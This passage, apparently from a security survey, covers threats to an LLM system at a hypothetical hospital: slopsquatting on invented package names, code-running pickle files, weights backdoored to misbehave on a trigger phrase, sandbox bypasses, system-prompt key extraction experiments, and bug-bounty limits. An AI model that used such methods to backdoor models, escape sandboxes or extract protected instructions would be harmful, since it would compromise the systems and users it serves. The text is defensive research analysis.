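### Packages that models invent

Programmers install most packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and almost anyone can publish there. When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices can register the name, upload malware and wait for the model to recommend the package to somebody else. This attack is called slopsquatting.

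Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, which named 2.23 million packages. Of these, 19.7% weren't in the registries, including 205,474 different invented names. To find out whether the errors were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. The repeated names are the valuable ones for an attacker because they are predictable.

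Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names they suggested against the live registries.

| Models | Share of package names that were invented |
|---|---|
| Three commercial models, all from OpenAI (Spracklen and colleagues) | 5.2% on average |
| Thirteen open models (Spracklen and colleagues) | 21.7% on average |
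| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Churilov) | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Churilov) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Churilov) | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, an open model (Churilov) | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Churilov) | 5.0% |

Commercial models have barely improved on this measure. Churilov also concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed, but that conclusion rests on a single large open model, while most of the open models in the earlier study were small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The two studies also collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues found installation commands in only 7% of the output, so they also asked each model which packages its code needed. Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements in the code. A model may well invent more names when asked for a list.

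Small differences in method can change the measured hallucination rates a lot. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mostly because they counted correct code as wrong whenever a package had different names in the registry and in code. Both studies can also undercount invented names, because they exclude any name already in the registry. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which tested small models on a local machine, reports that half of their hallucinated names already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Checking only whether a package exists would let all of those through.

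### Evidence of exploitation

The first demonstrations were harmless. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending a package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. He registered an empty package under that name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. That number doesn't show how many people were following a model's advice. The security company Aikido says Alibaba had copied the invented command into the instructions for one of its public projects, so some people may have got it there. In January 2026 an Aikido researcher registered another such name, react-codeshift, after finding that agents were already trying to run it. A model had apparently created the name by merging those of two real packages, without anyone planting it.

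Malicious cases are harder to confirm. Particle News reports that Koi Security found 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and that the operators had registered some of them under the kind of names coding assistants invent. The packages listed no dependencies but fetched more code from the attackers' server during installation, so inspecting the package alone could miss the harmful part. They stole passwords and access tokens. This is probably the closest case to large-scale exploitation, although a download doesn't prove that a model suggested the package.

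Churilov's data allow a rough estimate of the risk. Of 2,282 names that the five models invented in April 2026, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If the hospital's programmers made 1,000 requests and installed everything the model named, between 22 and 34 of the answers would include an invented name. If all invented names were equally common, the programmers would have a 1–1.5% chance of installing the known malware over those 1,000 requests. The true risk could be higher, because Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the other packages. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

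Churilov's list of 104 package names that all five models invent became public by accident, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. About 1% of both the published and unpublished names were registered, but the groups were so small that an increase of less than tenfold could have gone undetected.

Most malicious packages don't need a language model. In August 2026, Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) described 846 components that delivered malware for Windows, Linux and macOS. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) reports 789 different packages in the same campaign, published from many disposable accounts, that ran as soon as somebody installed or imported them. A programmer at the hospital could have installed one while building either the assistant or the canteen's website.

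### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as data. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores a series of steps for rebuilding them, and a step can call a function. Loading a pickle file therefore runs a small program written by whoever made the file. An attacker can add a harmful step to a file of genuine weights, so that loading the file carries out the attack and the model still works normally afterwards.

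Frameworks have had similar flaws in how they load simpler files. Liu and colleagues list a LangChain function that could execute code while loading a prompt template. Langflow, a tool for assembling LLM applications, had a comparable flaw in how it loaded saved projects. A hospital might reasonably let staff exchange prompt templates without a security check, since a template is supposed to be plain text.

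Formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only numbers and a short header that gives their names, shapes and positions, so the file contains no instructions for the loading program to run. The hospital still has to check for extra code, because some models come with Python files that the loading program will run if the user allows it.

A model file in a safe format can still contain weights trained to misbehave. An attacker can fine-tune a public model to behave normally until a certain phrase appears, then publish it under a trustworthy-looking name. A malware scanner won't detect the hidden behaviour because every number in the file is valid. Testing the model on ordinary inputs won't reveal it either, unless one of them happens to contain the phrase. An adapter can carry the same kind of behaviour in a much smaller file, and staff may check it less carefully because they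 consider it a minor add-on.

### Ordinary flaws by a new route

Most of these threats combine an old weakness with a new way of reaching it. Liu and colleagues trace the framework flaws to executing untrusted code, which programmers have known to avoid for decades. An attacker can now exploit this weakness in plain language, without knowing how to program. Liu and colleagues also point out that many different prompts can produce the same code, so filtering prompts is a poor defence. The usual fix still applies, which is to avoid running the code or to isolate it.

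Models inventing package names is a new kind of error, but attackers can exploit it only because registries have always let anyone claim unused names. Pickle files and the Flooding Dropper campaign are ordinary software problems that also affect LLM systems. Only tampered weights are specific to machine learning, and they would be a threat even if the surrounding software had no flaws.

Research on these flaws is hard to count because the total depends on which threats are included. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (Yao et al., 2023) classifies remote code execution and supply-chain flaws as threats not inherent to AI, so a count of only inherent threats would leave out nearly all of this research. If the rule were instead that a language model must take part in the attack, the count would include the 17 flaws that Liu and colleagues could trigger with a prompt,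 but not the other three.

The way weaknesses are categorized could also make the supply chain look more neglected than it is. Singh and colleagues map OWASP's supply-chain risk to two weaknesses: including functions from an untrusted source, and downloading code without checking its integrity. They put unsafe deserialization, the weakness behind pickle attacks, under improper output handling, and code injection under prompt injection. A paper on malicious model files and the paper by Liu and colleagues could therefore both count towards other risks.

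### Signatures, inventories and installation rules

The hospital should accept only model formats that store nothing but numbers, and refuse models that need their own code. It should also compare each file's cryptographic fingerprint or signature with the publisher's. This check catches a swapped file, but it doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest or an intruder has taken over the publisher's account. It is also little help with the compressed copies of popular models that volunteers upload, because even a harmless copy won't match the original's fingerprint.

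For packages, the hospital can keep an approved list with fixed versions and block all other installs on the server. Waiting a week or two before installing new packages would also help, because registries and security companies often find malware quickly. Automatically checking whether a name exists is less useful. Churilov describes a related weakness in a recent method that trains models to stop inventing names. The method uses the registry to determine which names are real, so an attacker can make an invented name look valid by registering it first.

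An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists every component and its version. For an LLM system it should also cover the weights, the adapters, the model each adapter was built for, and the tool servers with their current descriptions. Chu provides a machine-readable format for agents and a program that checks whether an inventory is valid. An inventory doesn't prevent the first infection, but when someone publishes a list of 846 malicious components, the hospital can use it to find out whether it installed any of them. If it did, Sonatype advises treating the machine as compromised and replacing passwords only after cleaning it, because otherwise the malware could steal the new ones.

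### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can do, so it protects against harmful code that got past every other check. Sandboxes vary a lot in quality. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, blocked certain words and functions in the model's code, but Liu and colleagues got around this using features built into Python. They also bypassed a fix in another framework, LlamaIndex, through a third-party package. Lists of forbidden functions are unreliable because a programming language usually offers several ways to do the same thing.

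Auto-GPT's containers resisted attacks better but ran code more slowly. Other researchers had earlier escaped them by overwriting the file that configured them. A few apps ran the model's code in the user's browser, which Liu and colleagues say solves the problem for the server. However, this approach supports fewer packages and can be very slow the first time. It also moves the code to the doctor's computer, where the browser's sandbox has to contain it.

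An assistant that summarises letters does not need to run generated code, so the hospital's best protection is to leave the feature off. If the hospital does need to run generated code, it should use a fresh container for each task, with no network connection and a copy of only the data that the task requires. Cutting off the network matters most, because the attacks by Liu and colleagues did far more damage when the server could contact outside machines.

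### How much research there is now

Older comparisons suggest that this area has been neglected. De Maio and colleagues cited three papers on dependency risks, and only a few of the earlier reviews compared by Moia and colleagues treat the supply chain as a target. Some of the gap comes from where people publish. Chu acknowledges that the agent survey's search left out most company advisories and hacker conference talks, where many software flaws first become public.

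The number of academic papers has also grown. Chu's latest search found eight papers on attacks that act on an agent's ecosystem within a single call, up from four, and Chu counts seven peer-reviewed papers on MCP security. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* collects 116 vulnerabilities in the use of models and in the software around them, to test whether language models can repair the flaws. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites two more supply-chain papers from 2026, one on malicious intermediaries and one on the add-on skills that agents load. Researchers have also published a large study of invented packages, a replication and several proposed defences.

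These threats no longer lack primary studies, except for slow ecosystem attacks. Chu found only one paper on those that unfold across sessions, none on the slowest kind, and no defences against either. There is little direct evidence of how often people install malware because a model recommended it, since registries can count downloads but don't record what prompted them.

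## Why some threats receive little research

Most of the threats to the hospital's assistant now have a fair number of primary studies, so two narrower kinds of neglect need explaining. Surveys of LLM security omitted several threats for years, and some kinds of experiment are still rare, such as full-scale training on generated text, gradient updates that combine millions of tokens, and attacks on live services.

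The table sets out six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Premises | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and access | Training and serving large models takes machines and data that most academics lack | Cheap threats get more papers than expensive ones | Conjecture |
| Ease of demonstration | A prompt attack needs only a chat window, and benchmarks attract papers | Attacks that work within one conversation get the most papers | Conjecture, though some paper counts fit |
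| Unclear definitions | Researchers avoid problems in which attacks look like ordinary failures | Clearly defined threats get more papers | Conjecture |
| Divided disciplines | Specialists in hardware, networks and privacy publish elsewhere, under other names | Security surveys omit threats that other fields study | Partly measured |
| Limits on testing | Companies forbid some tests and pay nothing for others | Researchers use simulations and open models instead of live services | Rules documented, effect unmeasured |
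| Deserved neglect | Some attacks need an unrealistic attacker | Neglected threats have the least realistic attackers | Conjecture, with some evidence about real attackers |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they often predict the same gap. For example, cost, company rules and a lack of real attackers would each make denial-of-service experiments on live systems rare. Cases where the explanations predict different things are the most useful for telling them apart.

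### Cost and access

De Maio and colleagues found fewer papers on training than on inference, and suggested that the difference was "likely due to the high computational demands and complexity involved." They didn't measure budgets or ask researchers why they chose their subjects.

High research costs do not explain the paper counts well. Deployment had the fewest papers, although many deployment threats are cheap to study. For example, an ordinary laptop is enough to trace function calls in a public framework or register an unused package name.

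Researchers have also made threats to training affordable to study by using small models. The language models in the collapse experiments had at most about half a billion weights, and Shrikanth and colleagues recovered other participants' sentences from a model with 160 million. Such results may not hold for larger models. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found that in 34 of them, researchers applied conclusions from the models they had tested to other models, often larger ones, without enough evidence. Cost may be one reason, but convenience could also explain it.

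Even a university with plenty of processors can't see the updates that hospitals exchange, a provider's query logs or real discharge letters. Zhang and colleagues observe that white-box methods dominate research on excessive output from language models, which makes commercial services hard to study. Researchers seem to have kept studying the threat by using models whose weights they could download. Cost and access therefore explain which models researchers use much better than they explain which threats researchers study.

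### Ease of demonstration

An experiment by Evertz and colleagues shows how convenient prompt attacks are to study. They put a secret key in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried 16 kinds of prompt attack on ten versions of OpenAI's models. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the answer. A thousand short exchanges per version were enough for a clear comparison, with success rates ranging from 0.1% for one version of GPT-4o to 16.1% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

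Threats that act slowly take more work to study. Studying memory poisoning requires filling a system's memory, simulating several sessions and checking the later answers, while studying model collapse requires retraining a model many times. In Chu's counts, papers on attacks that work within one call or session far outnumber papers on slower attacks, which fits this explanation.

Ease of demonstration can explain why there are so many papers on prompt attacks, but it doesn't explain why other easy attacks, such as denial of service, got less attention. Counting the tokens in an answer is as easy as looking for a key in it, and the attack by Gao and colleagues on GPT-4o cost less than a dollar, but most surveys still left denial of service out.

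The claim that benchmarks attract papers is also hard to confirm. In Chu's latest search, the number of papers on the slowest attacks against the model itself rose from two to six. One of the new papers was the benchmark BackdoorLLM, which probably appeared too late to have inspired the others. Papers on cross-session memory attacks also became more common, although Chu knew of no benchmark for those. Researchers don't need a benchmark to start work on a threat, but having one may speed up the research. The release of *MemPoison* in 2026 makes this testable. If benchmarks attract papers, research on memory poisoning should now grow faster than research on other slow attacks.

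### Research habits in 72 papers

Evertz and colleagues measured how often nine methodological pitfalls occur in the papers on language models and security that appeared in 2023 and 2024 at eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering. These pitfalls can distort a result or make it impossible to reproduce. Fifteen researchers reviewed the papers, with two judging each one independently and then discussing their differences.

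Every paper had at least one pitfall. For each pitfall, the table shows how many papers the reviewers found it fully, partly or probably present in, and how many of those papers discussed it.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which version of a model the researchers used | At least 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
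| Model cuts off long inputs | 24 | 10 |
| Same prompt for every model, or a poor one | 23 | 5 |
| Model may rely on irrelevant features | 22 | 2 |
| Training data from the internet, with no check for poisoning | 20 | 0 |
| Labels written by a model, with no check | 15 | 9 |
| Training on machine-written text, with a risk of collapse | At least 10 | 0 |

Overall, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfall cases. None mentioned data poisoning or model collapse as a risk to its own results, although the reviewers had repeatedly found both pitfalls. Security researchers were therefore using data that might have been poisoned or machine-written, and referees at leading conferences accepted papers that did not discuss this risk.

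Evertz and colleagues interpret this omission as a lack of awareness. That is plausible for model collapse, because the best-known paper on it appeared in a journal only in 2024, although a preprint had been available since 2023. But researchers can know about a weakness and leave it out because they are short of space or don't want to give referees a reason to reject the paper. The judgements are also somewhat subjective. The reviewers' agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

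The study provides much less evidence about how researchers choose their topics. Nearly half of the 72 papers use language models as tools, for example to find or repair bugs. Evertz and colleagues sort the rest into two broad groups, the security of language models and the safety of generative AI, without counting papers on each threat. They also had no information about projects that researchers considered and dropped. The quality of a field's research practices doesn't determine whether it studies the right threats.

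### Unclear definitions

The literature on model collapse has kept growing despite competing definitions of the term, which suggests that unclear definitions don't put researchers off. The disagreement may even have encouraged research, because each side wanted evidence for its own definition.

The explanation is more plausible if it is limited to threats without an attacker. Security researchers are used to starting from a threat model, which needs an attacker, and model collapse usually has none, so they could reasonably leave it to people who study training data. The same reasoning would explain why papers on poisoned retrieval contain so little about outdated documents and missing permissions, which would harm the hospital without anyone intending it.

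Among denial-of-service threats, overthinking is harder to distinguish from normal behaviour than unbounded drift is. Zhang and colleagues say this is partly why research on the causes of overthinking is limited, but that recent studies have given a fairly comprehensive picture of overthinking in reasoning models. Difficulty distinguishing a threat from normal behaviour seems to make the threat harder to explain, but doesn't seem to discourage researchers from demonstrating it.

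It is also unclear whether confused terminology causes the shortage of papers on a subject or results from it. Inconsistent names can make keyword searches miss papers, so some subjects may be less neglected than they seem.

### Divided disciplines

The evidence that divisions between disciplines contribute to this neglect is better because it can be counted. Model collapse is the clearest case. Schaeffer and colleagues found about five times as many papers on it, mostly outside security research, as De Maio and colleagues cited months later.

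Chu describes how the search for a survey of 116 papers could leave out relevant work. It combined words for agents with words for security, so it could miss a paper about an "LLM-driven web crawler" that never used the word "agent." The citation threshold for older preprints favoured formal conferences over industry work. Two of the survey's clearest real-world cases were the AI-run espionage campaign and the flaw in a Claude browser extension. Chu found them only by following citations, because the database search excluded that kind of report.

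De Maio and colleagues also left out technical reports, policy papers and working papers. This reduces coverage of some subjects more than others. New jailbreaks usually appear in academic papers, but a flaw in a serving engine may appear only in an advisory from the engine's developers, and a security company may describe a malicious package in a blog post the day it finds the package.

This explanation accounts well for threats missing from surveys, but not for experiments that nobody in any field has published. It's not clear how much of the remaining gap a wider search would close. A reviewer could find out by searching the literature on networks, hardware, privacy and machine learning for one threat, such as timing leaks, under every name in use. If this tripled the number of papers found, most of the apparent neglect of that threat would have come from incomplete searches.

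### Limits on testing

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. The rules also set out which tests the company will tolerate, so studying a threat that the rules exclude is unpaid and risky.

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes denial of service from rewards unless the company decides otherwise. It also forbids testers from starting such an attack or using tools that generate a lot of traffic. Its other exclusions include dependency hijacking, physical compromise and anything involving an insider, which rules out several of the threats to the hospital. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, has similar exclusions and also excludes adversarial testing of the company's models.

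OpenAI's security bounty doesn't name denial of service, but its rules require testers to avoid disrupting systems or harming the user experience. The page is undated, so the rules may have changed. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent in at least half of attempts. SecurityWeek reports that its rewards go up to $7,500. The new programme doesn't list denial of service either, although OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm.

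Google is more open to such reports. SecurityWeek says the company's AI bounty covers attacks that cause persistent denial of service, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* also lists denial of service among the covered flaws, with rewards of up to $20,000 before bonuses. A single long, expensive answer probably doesn't count as persistent.

| Programme | Denial of service | Jailbreaks |
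|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | No reward, and testers must not attempt it | Out of scope |
| Anthropic, model safety | Outside the programme | Pays for those that get past its Constitutional Classifiers |
| OpenAI, security | Not named, but testers must not disrupt systems | Out of scope |
| OpenAI, safety | Not listed | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns |
| Google, AI | Covered if persistent | Content problems go through reporting tools in the product |

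The last column of the table is evidence against the idea that threats are neglected because they lack bounty rewards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main bounties exclude jailbreaks too, yet jailbreaks are among the most studied threats. Anthropic does have a separate programme for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Still, researchers had published a great many jailbreaks without relying on bounties, presumably because they valued publication itself.

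Banning a type of security test is different from offering no reward for it. Someone who tries a jailbreak usually affects only their own conversation, while someone who floods a service may affect thousands of paying customers. Companies therefore have a good reason to forbid flooding, and university ethics boards would probably object to it too.

The published experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues filled the memory of their own processor, and *Chatter Attack* used a simulated service to measure the effect on other users. Neither denial-of-service experiment could show how a large provider's system would respond. Researchers who used commercial models mostly measured the length of individual answers, which is much less disruptive.

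Some tests on live services are possible despite the bans. Gu and colleagues looked for shared caches using their own accounts, so they didn't need to access another customer's data. The bans therefore explain the shortage of evidence on large-scale disruption fairly well, but not the shortage on quieter leaks. It is hard to know how many studies the bans have prevented, because abandoned projects don't get published.

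### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who break a company's terms of use risk losing their accounts or being sued, even if they mean well. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers follow established practice for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from losing their accounts.

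The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that this shouldn't be "at the sole discretion" of the companies, and they say Meta and Anthropic had reserved the decision for themselves. More than two years later, Anthropic's bounty policy still grants safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination." Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules. It also promises not to take legal action over their research, but the promise doesn't mention their accounts. OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model behaviour that follows its policy, even though its bounty doesn't pay for that research.

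Stronger protection would probably help people who study leaks through APIs or hidden prompts, since their tests can look like abuse to automated monitoring. It would do little for research on denial of service, because a promise not to sue can't make it safe to overload a server that other people are using, and a company making that promise would almost certainly exclude such tests. A separate copy of the serving system with no customers on it would help these researchers much more. Providers could rent one out for a few hours at a time, though they might worry about revealing how their systems work.

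### Deserved neglect

Researchers may also be right to ignore an attack that no real attacker would choose. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they brought together people from industry and universities and described a gap between researchers and practitioners. They couldn't identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

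The idea still has support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues in its discussion of network intrusion detectors. It argues that a real intruder can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it either. Simple changes to the traffic are more practical because they require no knowledge of the model. This conclusion helps the paper's own case against resource-intensive defences, but the reasoning is sensible, since attackers tend to use the easiest method that works.

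The same is probably true of language models. A criminal who wants to run up the hospital's bill would find it much easier to steal an API key than to search for a prompt that delays the stop token. But defenders are in a weaker position here than in intrusion detection, because the weights of many language models are public.

The finding also has little to do with gradient leakage, in which attackers read gradients they already receive. Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for attackers who compute gradients to fool a model.

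A threat's realism only partly explains how much research it receives. Very few papers study deliberate model collapse, as expected for an attack that needs enormous resources and has an unclear motive. Gradient leakage has plenty of papers, even though few organisations are known to fine-tune large language models jointly. White-box attacks that prolong answers account for a large share of the papers on denial of service, while stolen accounts, which criminals already exploit, have attracted much less academic interest.

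Researchers have legitimate reasons to study unrealistic attackers. A defence that survives a white-box attack should also survive weaker ones, and an attack that costs too much to run today may be affordable in a few years. It is reasonable to judge that some threats deserve little research, but researchers generally haven't divided their time according to how much research each threat deserves.

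### Attention and recorded incidents

The strongest objection to calling any of these threats neglected is that researchers should focus on attacks that people are already using. Unlike a laboratory demonstration, a recorded incident proves that an attack works outside the laboratory and that somebody wanted to carry it out. Researchers have limited time, and studying a hypothetical attack leaves less of it for attacks that are already hurting people. On this view, a threat with few papers and few incidents has about the right amount of research.

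Prompt injection would have missed the top ten in OWASP's 2026 list if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. If research should follow recorded harm, then the case against studying neglected threats also applies to prompt injection, the most popular subject in the field. Supporters of that standard can reply, as OWASP does, that strong defences keep successful prompt injections rare, but they would then be accepting that a low incident count can have causes other than a lack of danger.

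A low count can also mean that nobody was looking. Let d be the chance that an attack ends up in a public record. If attacks are independent, the chance that N of them leave no record at all is

(1 − d)ᴺ.

If half of all attacks become public, ten attacks would all go unrecorded only about once in 1,000 times, so an empty record would be good evidence that few attacks had happened. It would be much weaker evidence if only one attack in 100 became public, because even 100 attacks would then leave no record 37% of the time. Ranking threats by their number of recorded attacks can mislead for the same reason. A threat with 20 attacks and a 50% chance of discovery for each produces ten records on average, while a threat with 500 attacks and a 1% chance produces five.

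This reply works for only some of the threats to the hospital. The operator of the federated server can study the hospitals' updates without sending any unusual messages. An eavesdropper only listens, and a thief who has copied the vector database can recover text from it on their own computer. A lack of incidents is almost no evidence of how often these attacks happen. By contrast, a stolen API key produces a bill, and malicious packages leave files that security companies actively search for. If such an attack rarely appears in the records, it probably is fairly rare. Denial of service falls in between, because users notice an outage immediately but often can't tell whether an attacker caused it.

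The reply also has to be used with restraint, because it could justify research on any imagined threat. An invisible attack deserves research only if there is other evidence for it, such as a working demonstration, an attacker who plausibly has the necessary access, and something for that attacker to gain. Gradient leakage and embedding inversion have both been demonstrated, but whether an attacker would plausibly have access and something to gain depends on who runs the server and who could steal the vectors.

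Better monitoring would settle more of this than further argument. The hospital could add letters about invented patients to its joint training data and its vector store, and keep these letters away from doctors. Each invented patient would have a different phone number that rings at the security office, so a call would show that the text had leaked and which collection it came from. Years without a call would be weak evidence that nothing had leaked, since a thief might never use the numbers, but the hospital has even less evidence now.
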